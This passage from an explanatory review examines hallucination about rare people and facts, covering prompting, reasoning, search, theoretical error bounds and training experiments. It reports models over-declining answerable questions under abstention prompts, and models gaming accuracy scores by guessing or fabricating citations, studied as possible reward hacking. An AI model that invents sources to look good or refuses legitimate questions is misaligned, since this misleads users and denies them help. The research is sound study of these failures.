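| 8B | 13% | 7.1 | 48% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 14B | 14% | 8.3 | 67% | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 32B | 11% | 7.9 | 65% | 5.1 | 2.8 |

Between the 0.6B and 1.7B Qwen3 models, the share of supported claims rises, but so does the number of unsupported ones, because the answers get longer. From 4B upwards, the gain in accuracy outweighs the effect of the extra length. The larger Pythia models, whose biographies of very rare people contained more false claims, were probably too weak to reach that point. The three largest Qwen3 models also made no claims at all in more of their answers than the smaller ones did, which also suggests that larger models don't necessarily guess more.

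The results are less clear for names that users had asked chatbots about. Chakrabarti tested models on 48 entities from WildHallucinations, half of them without a Wikipedia page. The share of supported claims rose with size among the Llama and OLMo models, but in Qwen3 it rose from 17% at 0.6B to 42% at 14B and then fell to 37% at 32B. This fall could be due to chance, since each model gave only one response for each of the 48 names. The grader also checked claims against a fixed set of web pages for each name, so it may have marked some of the larger models' true claims as unsupported.

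## What changes when the prompt changes

Rewording a question or adding instructions to it may change what a model recalls, so that it gives a correct answer it would otherwise have missed, or may change only how readily it answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. If a new prompt makes it decline 50 of them, leaving 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, it has avoided 40 errors and lost 10 correct answers, but has recalled nothing new. If it still answers all 100 and now gets 50 right, its recall has improved.

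### "Yo be real"

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes an early experiment of this kind, an informal exchange about GPT-3 in 2020. Kevin Lacker had found that GPT-3 answered absurd questions as readily as sensible ones. It answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded that GPT-3 was only trying to write what the AI in the conversation would say, not to be right. He added an introduction to the prompt describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then answered "yo be real" to the question about bonks.

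GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of 36% as the first token, but it still gave 17.5% to the token that led to the wrong answer, "A quoit has two bonks." The introduction made GPT-3 less likely to answer the question without giving it any information about quoits.

In a longer test, with 13 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 recognised 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. It rejected some questions that it could answer. It replied "yo be real" when asked how a computer hard drive works, but explained it correctly when the tester forced it to start an answer. Both examples beginning with "How" had been nonsense, and once the tester added two sensible ones, GPT-3 answered the question. It still rejected every question about rainbows in Hawaii, presumably because one of the nonsense examples mentioned both. Worked examples can therefore make a model react to superficial features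 of a question.

GPT-3 also rejected about half of the questions that made sense but had no knowable answer, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Caesar. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He tested this with a prompt that offered "I don't know" for meaningful questions and kept "yo be real" for pure nonsense.

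GPT-3 still sometimes labeled meaningful questions as nonsense, and it responded "I don't know" to some very easy ones, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it did answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was unreliable.

Davis also asked GPT-3 some of the questions without offering "I don't know" as an option. GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know". On this small subset, the option removed errors without losing any correct answers, even though a person would have found some of the questions easy. Neither experiment tested rare names systematically, and GPT-3 is now old. However, a question such as "Who was Edvin Munck?" is unusual but sensible, which is the kind Davis expected such a prompt to handle badly.

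### Instructions to decline

In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The first test had 50 questions, ten of them answerable from a supplied text. The other 40 came with no text, an unhelpful text, two contradictory texts, or pressure to answer confidently. The second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and supplied no text.

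| Model | Hallucinated, no instruction (50 questions) | Hallucinated, with instruction | Answerable questions declined, with instruction | Abstained on the 100 questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 1 of 10 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 0 of 10 | 62% |

The instruction prevented nearly all the unsupported answers in the first test, and each GPT-4o model gave only one fewer correct answer. But the test had just ten answerable questions, so the true drop in correct answers could easily be several times larger or close to zero.

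The 100% in the last column mainly measures how closely the models followed the instruction. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, because the prompt contained no evidence. Without the instruction, all three models answered all 100 questions and presumably got some right, and the instruction would have suppressed those correct answers too. A model that follows the instruction this strictly may decline to say where Dante was born, so the instruction is a poor way to get reliable answers from memory.

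Hintsanen also combined the instruction with a program that asks a question several times, rephrases it and blocks the answer if it has too little support. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstention rate on the 100 questions from 62% to 100%. However, a third of the program's score depends on how much the answer overlaps with a supplied text. That part is always zero when a model answers from memory, so the program would probably block many correct answers.

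A more selective instruction describes when a model should decline to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested such an instruction on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Models abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were inappropriate did not rise significantly. The researchers still doubt that the instruction improves a model's ability to reason about uncertainty.

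None of these tests compared rare entities with famous ones. The best evidence for rare names is still the Head-to-Tail benchmark, where giving models the option to answer "unsure" reduced wrong answers. In all these cases the instruction changed how readily the models answered, but nothing suggests that it helped them recall more.

### An "Unknown" option as a trigger

Merely listing "Unknown" among the possible answers can cause a model to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false given some statements. They then repeated the problems with "Unknown" as a third option. The table shows their results averaged over the models and two sets of problems. Any answer other than the correct one or "Unknown" counts as wrong.

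| Options | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, False | 79% | 21% | Not offered |
| True, False, Unknown | 59% | 6% | 35% |

The extra option reduced wrong answers by about 15 percentage points, but it also reduced correct answers by about 20 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The team argues that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention. That seems partly right, but an unsure person who had to choose between "True", "False" and "Cerulean" might also guess that the odd word meant doubtful cases.

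The models' abstentions were also somewhat informative about which problems they could solve. If the models had declined 35% of the problems at random, they would have lost about 27 percentage points of correct answers and avoided only 7 points of wrong ones. When Ling and colleagues then removed the option to decline, the models got about 66% of the problems they had declined right, well below their usual 79%. A model would score about the same on those problems if it could solve a third of them and had a 50% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

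The effect almost disappeared in ordinary multiple-choice questions with four substantive answers, so it may not carry over to open questions about people. Because the problems supplied all the necessary facts, the study also did not test recall or rare names. It does show that a model that abstains may still have the answer.

### Stating a penalty for wrong answers

A prompt can also tell the model how costly an error is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

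p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. The penalty is 1 point with t = 0.5, the same as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and 9 points with t = 0.9.

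The next table shows the effect of a threshold of 0.75 on an invented set of 100 questions about little-known people.

| Questions | Chance of being right | Right if answered | Wrong if answered | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 | Answer |
| 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 | Decline |
| 30 | 20% | 6 | 24 | Decline |

A model that answers every question gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. If it answers only the first group, it gets 36 right and 4 wrong, for a score of 36 − 3 × 4 = 24. The rule prevents 36 wrong answers but loses 24 correct ones, without changing the model's knowledge.

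The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If the model were 90% confident in its answers in the first group but only 70% were right, it would get 28 right and 12 wrong and score −8, which is worse than if it had declined every question.

The studies by Hintsanen, Kirichenko and colleagues, and Ling and colleagues don't show how closely models follow such a rule, because they changed the instructions or options without stating a penalty. A direct test would put the same questions to a model with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model that followed the rule would decline more often at each higher threshold, and the share of its answers that were correct would stay above the threshold. A model that declined equally often at all three would be responding to the permission to decline but not to the size of the penalty. The test would also have to report results separately for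 famous and obscure entities to show that the rule works for rare names.

Models will probably follow the rule imperfectly. Ling and colleagues found that a meaningless option can produce abstentions, which is hard to explain if a model simply compares its confidence with a threshold. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. If Yona and colleagues are right that models can't separate their true answers from their false ones very well, even a model that followed the rule would discard many correct answers.

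### Demanding confidence or truthfulness

Ten of Hintsanen's unanswerable questions came with a demand for a confident answer, and ten others simply came without a useful text. Without the instruction to abstain, GPT-4o mini answered five questions in the first group and one in the second (the second figure is derived from its overall results). This is only weak evidence that the demand caused the extra answers, because the two groups contained different questions. With the instruction, GPT-4o mini answered no questions in either group, even though the demand was still there.

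Asking a model to be truthful doesn't reliably reduce invented facts. When Ivgi and colleagues told models to complete a list using only facts they were sure of, nearly all the models produced more false items. An instruction such as "say 'unsure' if you don't know" seems safer than asking for accuracy, because it tells the model what to write when it has no answer.

Users also express certainty about their own beliefs. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) examines how phrases such as "I'm sure it's", "I think it's" and "Wikipedia says it's" affect a model's answers. A user who wrongly writes "I'm sure Edvin Munck was a composer" has expressed confidence and supplied a false fact, and the false fact alone can mislead a model.

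### Adding details and rewording false premises

Xu and Ma (2024), in *DecoPrompt*, studied false statements that a model could reject when asked directly. For example, when asked who invented the ZeroGravity Boot, a made-up product, Llama 2 13B said that there was no such thing. But when the prompt falsely described Alexander Whitley as its inventor and asked for more information, the model called him a renowned innovator. Similarly, in PhantomBench, models explained what invented names meant about twice as often as they wrongly confirmed that the named things existed.

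Xu and Ma used two sets of false statements. One attributed invented achievements to people with made-up names, and the other credited real books to celebrities who hadn't written them. They tested each model only on statements whose subject it had handled correctly when asked directly, so its errors didn't come from missing knowledge.

Their method asks for several rewordings of a prompt and chooses the one that the model finds least surprising. It measures surprise as

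−(1 ÷ m) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where m is the number of tokens in the prompt. A prompt made of predictable words gets a low score. Xu and Ma had noticed that models accepted false statements more often when this score was high.

| Model | Invented achievements, original | After rewording | Wrong authors, original | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
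| Llama 2 13B | 14.7% | 11.1% | 49.0% | 45.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.0% | 55.6% | 68.0% | 59.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 38.1% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 41.0% |

Rewording reduced false answers in seven of the eight comparisons, but the reduction was large only for Vicuna 13B on invented achievements. That improvement also depended on using the same model to choose the wording and to answer. When another model chose the wording, Vicuna 13B still gave false answers to 36–38% of the prompts. The method would be hard to use with a closed chatbot, because choosing the wording requires probabilities that users usually can't see.

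All four models are old and small, but the experiment clearly shows that a prompt's wording can change a model's readiness to reject the boot or name the right author, even when the model has already shown that it can. The study used book titles that the models knew, so it didn't test rare works.

It also shows that a model can still invent facts when the prompt includes true details about a person. One prompt gave the actress Monica Barbaro's date and place of birth, then falsely credited her with the novel *Time and Again*. The model accepted the claim and invented a plot for the book. When another prompt introduced her through her role in the television series *UnREAL*, the model said it could find no information about her writing the book. This is only one pair of prompts, but it suggests that adding a biography to a question that contains a false claim may produce a more convincing false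 answer.

Details can help when they identify which entity the user means. Adding "company" to "Apple" made models more likely to choose the right meaning in the test by Sedova and colleagues, although all the names in that test were famous. For Munck, adding "the Danish railway engineer" would probably help a model that had learned about him avoid confusing him with Edvard Munch, but it could also help a model that had learned nothing about him invent a plausible engineer. Separating the two effects would require testing the same rare names with and without identifying details and counting correct answers, inventions and abstentions.

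Other simple remedies for false premises have had mixed results. Xu and Ma report that, in earlier research, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made models accept false premises more often. Telling models to check the premise first made them perform worse on valid questions, which is the same kind of drawback that an instruction to decline has.

### Reasoning and recall

Unlike most of these changes, letting a model reason before it answers can improve its recall. This is surprising for a question such as "Where was Munck born?", which has no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, which can all answer with reasoning switched on or off. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so any difference in recall came from how it used them.

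The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions generated from templates, and nearly doubled it in some cases. The next experiments make it unlikely that most of this gain came from models becoming more willing to guess, though that would also produce a few more correct answers.

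The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The last row in the table comes from a different part of the study, so the comparison with it is approximate.

| Text before the answer | Correct on SimpleQA Verified | Correct on EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

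The model performs more computation as it processes the extra filler tokens, and it can apparently use this to find an answer even though the filler contains no facts. Writing the filler sentence only once helped less than repeating it, so the gain doesn't come simply from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler up to 2,048 tokens and then declined.

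Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With reasoning, or with enough repetitions of "Let me think.", it gave the correct year, 2018. In its reasoning, the model had only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run, so the content of the reasoning probably didn't help.

In other cases, the content of the reasoning helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model then did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it failed to name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but succeeded after seeing the first nine kings, which it had listed itself. The related names must have made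 the answer easier to retrieve, since the prompt did not contain it.

For single answers, the table suggests that filler alone provides most of the benefit. Gekhman and colleagues attribute more of it to the recalled facts, but they mainly study whether a correct answer appears in any of many attempts. A user who asks once will benefit less from reasoning than the results for 100 attempts suggest.

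The study doesn't sort its questions by how famous their subjects are, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts by popularity and found that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. Models may also need prompting to reason usefully. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested an explicit request to think step by step on two sets of factual questions, and concluded that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling facts.

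Reasoning also gives a model more chances to invent facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%.

Much of that difference probably arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When the team compared chains for the same question, those containing a false fact still did worse, but the gap appeared much smaller. Even this doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since both could result from an unlucky start. Still, an error in the visible reasoning about Munck's career gives users a reason to distrust the conclusion.

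### Reasoning and readiness to decline

Gekhman and colleagues measured correct answers, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes a model decline when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when a question had no proper answer. But the models in each pair also differ in training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing out a chain of reasoning.

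A second experiment did keep the model fixed. The team cut off the reasoning of s1.1, a model with 32 billion parameters, after between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, the model solved more of the answerable mathematics problems, but on problems with missing information it abstained less often in one set and no more often in another. The results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. A model can detect missing information in a mathematics problem by reading carefully, so these problems are quite different from questions about an obscure person.

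*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing rare names, with 350 short questions about either real but obscure things or invented ones. The obscure items included papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, especially on the obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

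Fan and colleagues also used the same templates for papers and artworks, and found that models tended to abstain on invented items but struggled with obscure real ones. They suggest that knowing a little about a real item encourages a model to guess. This supports a similar explanation by Bang and colleagues. It also suggests that invented names are a less reliable substitute for rare ones than the correlation in PhantomBench implies.

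More reasoning doesn't always reduce hallucination in longer answers either. HalluHard's main test requires factual claims with citations, and a claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium, and fell to 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. Higher effort also produced more claims, so a similar rate could mean more hallucinated claims in total.

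### Adding web search

Web search supplies facts the model may never have learned, so any improvement is weak evidence about what the model has stored in its parameters. HalluHard compared two models with and without web search in three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming.

| Model | Average rate without search | Average rate with search | Nonexistent or incorrect references, without → with search | Claims unsupported by the source, without → with search |
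|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

The two right-hand columns cover only the research questions. Search removed most of the bad references, but many claims still went beyond what their sources supported. The benefit varied by subject. With search, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's rose slightly on programming questions, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

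These rates are higher than the rate of false statements alone, because a true claim with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the published averages combine the two groups, so they don't show whether search helps more with obscure papers, where models have the least to recall, or with famous ones, where good sources are easier to find.

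## Why rare facts are hard to learn and why models guess

A model may lack a fact because its training text never stated it, or stated it too few times for the model to learn. The model could then decline to answer. It makes something up instead partly because of pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text, and partly because of how developers train and test the model afterward.

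### A lower limit on a base model's errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods at a certain rate, even if everything in its training text is true. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. For example, a model can't work out Edvin Munck's birthday if it has never seen the date. They see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that do follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

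The proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predicted a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, with the same probability in real text. A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate, for example by predicting the annual average chance of rain every day. Training pushes a base model towards calibration because rescaling probabilities that are consistently too high or too low improves the model's predictions.

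The other ingredient is the missing mass, the chance that the next statement from a source is one that the training text doesn't contain. Nobody can observe this chance directly, but it can be estimated from singletons, the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 birth notices, and 2,000 of them are about people who appear only once. If you remove one notice at random and look for the same person in the other 9,999, you will fail 20% of the time, because 20% of the notices are singletons. A new notice from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the collection.

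A calibrated model imitates the source, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes will belong to people who aren't in its training data. Each of those birthdays has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the model will get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

These errors are on the unseen birthdays, which even an ideal learner that remembered all 2,000 singletons would get wrong. A real model may also forget singletons, which would add to its errors.

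### The extended bound

The original proof covered models that write without a prompt and never decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added prompts and abstentions, and published a revised version in *Nature* the following year. Their argument turns a language model into a true-or-false classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They showed that

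error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones and δ is a measure of miscalibration. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are real training examples and half are random errors. A model that can't distinguish Munck's birthday from the 364 wrong dates does badly on this test, so it must also generate wrong dates.

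For arbitrary facts, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a more specific bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

wrong-answer rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of singletons divided by N, and E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The table shows the result for a calibrated model (δ = 0) when s is 20%.

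| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

The usual summary, that a base model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear once, is therefore a good approximation only for a large collection. The team also proved that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with a wrong-answer rate of about s, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

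### Assumptions and ways out

The bound assumes that the training text is free of errors and that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, with only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains falsehoods or states the same fact in several ways.

It also assumes that people ask about the same mix of names that appears in the training text. A model could get far fewer than 20% of birthdays wrong if users mostly ask about celebrities, but nearly all of them wrong if users mostly ask about people named in old family letters.

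A model can avoid guessing by abstaining, but this makes it less calibrated. In the example, a calibrated model gives high probabilities to the birthdays of known people and spreads its probability over all 365 dates for a stranger. It rates about 80% of its answers as likely, which matches the 80% of real notices that concern known people. If a developer trains it to answer "I don't know" about every stranger, it rates all of its answers as likely, compared with 80% in real text. The miscalibration δ then rises to 20 percentage points, and the bound falls to zero.

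Kalai and Vempala warn that their result doesn't prove hallucination is inevitable. They point out that OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after pretraining, which aimed partly to reduce hallucination, also made it less calibrated on a multiple-choice test. Adding admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text isn't enough, because a calibrated model would learn how often writers decline to give a birthday, not to decline when it doesn't know the birthday itself.

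Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that, under the assumptions of the original bound, a model that produces statements absent from its training text will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem. To avoid inventing an obscure person's birthday, for example, a model has to decline to answer or keep to statements in its training text.

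### Objections to the bound

Kalai and Vempala, like Das and Srivastava, assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that some are much more plausible than others, at least in science. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each has a 20% chance of being true, a model that draws on this frontier will produce, on average, one discovery for every four falsehoods. In their experiments, models proposed both chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on data with more singletons consistently made more correct discoveries.

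This doesn't help a model guess birthdays, which have no such structure. It matters more for a fact such as Munck's nationality, which a model can partly infer from his name. The bound therefore applies better to dates than to facts of this kind.

Models also make many errors that the bound doesn't predict. Kalai and Vempala expected few singletons among academic papers, because even uncited work appears on CVs and in several indexes. Yet models did almost as badly as possible when Zhong and colleagues asked who wrote papers with at most two citations. This doesn't contradict the bound, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store publications less reliably than databases do.

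That seems right, but it means singletons explain only part of the problem with rare names. BLOOM correctly answered only about a quarter of the trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training text, even though those facts were neither missing nor singletons.

### Why guessing raises test scores

The bound applies to base models, and developers could train them further to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a very unsure model therefore has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it says "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

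The team examined ten influential evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, saying "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors scores 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so the scores can affect a model's behaviour even if nobody trains it on the test questions.

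The team illustrated the problem by giving two OpenAI models the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction that made guessing the best choice. The guess rates are calculated from the team's figures.

| Model | Told to guess if unsure | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
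| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The instruction makes GPT-5-mini the more accurate of the two. It also shows that GPT-5-mini had been declining sensibly, because the model answered about 62 more questions per hundred than before but got only about 6 more right. Most people would prefer a model that declines those questions, yet ranking models by accuracy puts it lower.

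A second experiment tested a way to reduce errors. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined. The wrong-answer rates below are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
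| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method removed about two thirds of the errors for the first three models and about a third for Opus 4.5. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each test question how the answer will be scored. They tried this with the same four models, offering 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 for declining. This gives a model the same reason to decline as the penalty rule does at thresholds of the same values. In all cases but one, the models declined more often as the reward rose, so they responded to its size and not just to having permission to decline. But at the two higher rewards, all four models would have scored better by declining every question.

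### Does scoring cause the guessing?

These experiments show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that the scores caused models to guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of SimpleQA questions in 2024, when accuracy was already a standard measure, so developers can evidently build models that decline despite the incentive. The leading models that now decline often, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, appeared after Artificial Analysis introduced a score that penalises wrong answers. That timing fits the argument that scoring affects how often models guess, though the developers may have had other reasons.

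Naboulsi (2026) looked for more direct evidence in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure, such as by adding convincing references that don't exist. The study used 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to compare base models with versions that had received further training. The main analysis covered 12 versions of open models. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the further-trained versions.

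Asking for citations also made fabrication much more common in the further-trained models, but not in the base models as a group. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without data on whether the cited works existed. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

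However, fabrication did not rise most where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest, which contradicts one of Naboulsi's central predictions. The models may have produced citations when asked because they had learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, and that a proper test would have to change the reward during training. The incentive argument is a convincing reason to change the tests, but it is much less well established as an explanation of any particular model's behaviour.

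### Testing the bound on controlled training data

Researchers can't count every fact in a commercial model's training text, so they test the theory by training models on facts they control. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of singletons, which they call monofacts, while keeping the training set the same size.

The first experiments trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A generated record counted as false if it didn't match a real one. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%.

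The bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of singletons, so it doesn't predict 100% false records even when every fact is a singleton. Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide to the relationship between singletons and false records, and don't test the exact inequality. The result supports the predicted direction, but also shows that the share of singletons alone isn't a good estimate of the error rate.

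They then deliberately miscalibrated some models by giving extra weight to a few training examples. In some cases, giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training records, about 6%, halved the rate of false records. This is probably because the models became more confident about facts they had seen and produced new combinations less often.

The same approach gave mixed results for neural networks. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced false statements by roughly 40% in T5-small. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repetition near the end increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%. These reductions may also overstate the benefit, since a model could lower its error rate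 by often writing about the few people whose biographies were repeated.

### How many facts fit in a model

The bound assumes that a model of any size can remember everything it reads. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies to measure how much a real network can hold, and found a capacity of about two bits of knowledge per parameter. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A birthday takes log₂(365), or about 8.5 bits, and a full date of birth within a century takes about 15.

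By that measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, enough for about 900 million dates of birth. The real number would be lower, because the model would also have to store the names and everything else it has learned. Still, the estimate suggests that lack of space isn't the main reason a large model fails to learn when Munck was born.

Too little repetition is a bigger obstacle. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored two bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but only about one bit after 100 times. A person with a few web pages is mentioned far fewer than 100 times. The invented biographies were much tidier than web text, so the number of repetitions needed in ordinary training could be quite different.

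Xingyu Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024). They trained models on facts from databases and found that the number of facts a model memorised grew in proportion to its size. Extra passes through the data helped too, but each added less than the one before. They estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than that, but 100 passes is far more than usual in pretraining.

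Lu and colleagues also found that models favoured frequent facts, and that facts learned later could overwrite earlier ones. A rare fact has fewer chances to be relearned after it is overwritten. This is one plausible reason the recall laws fitted to released models depend on size and frequency.

### Training on a knowledge graph

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of model size and repetition together. A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Munck – born in – Aarhus". The researchers trained models with 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters on these triplets instead of ordinary text. They then gave each model a subject and a relation and asked it to supply the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if it didn't match any object listed for that subject and relation.

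Each triplet appeared once per pass, so the number of passes was the number of times a model saw each fact. On a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained for longer generally made fewer errors. Getting a model's error rate close to its minimum took at least 20 passes, whereas language models at the time were normally trained for one or a few.

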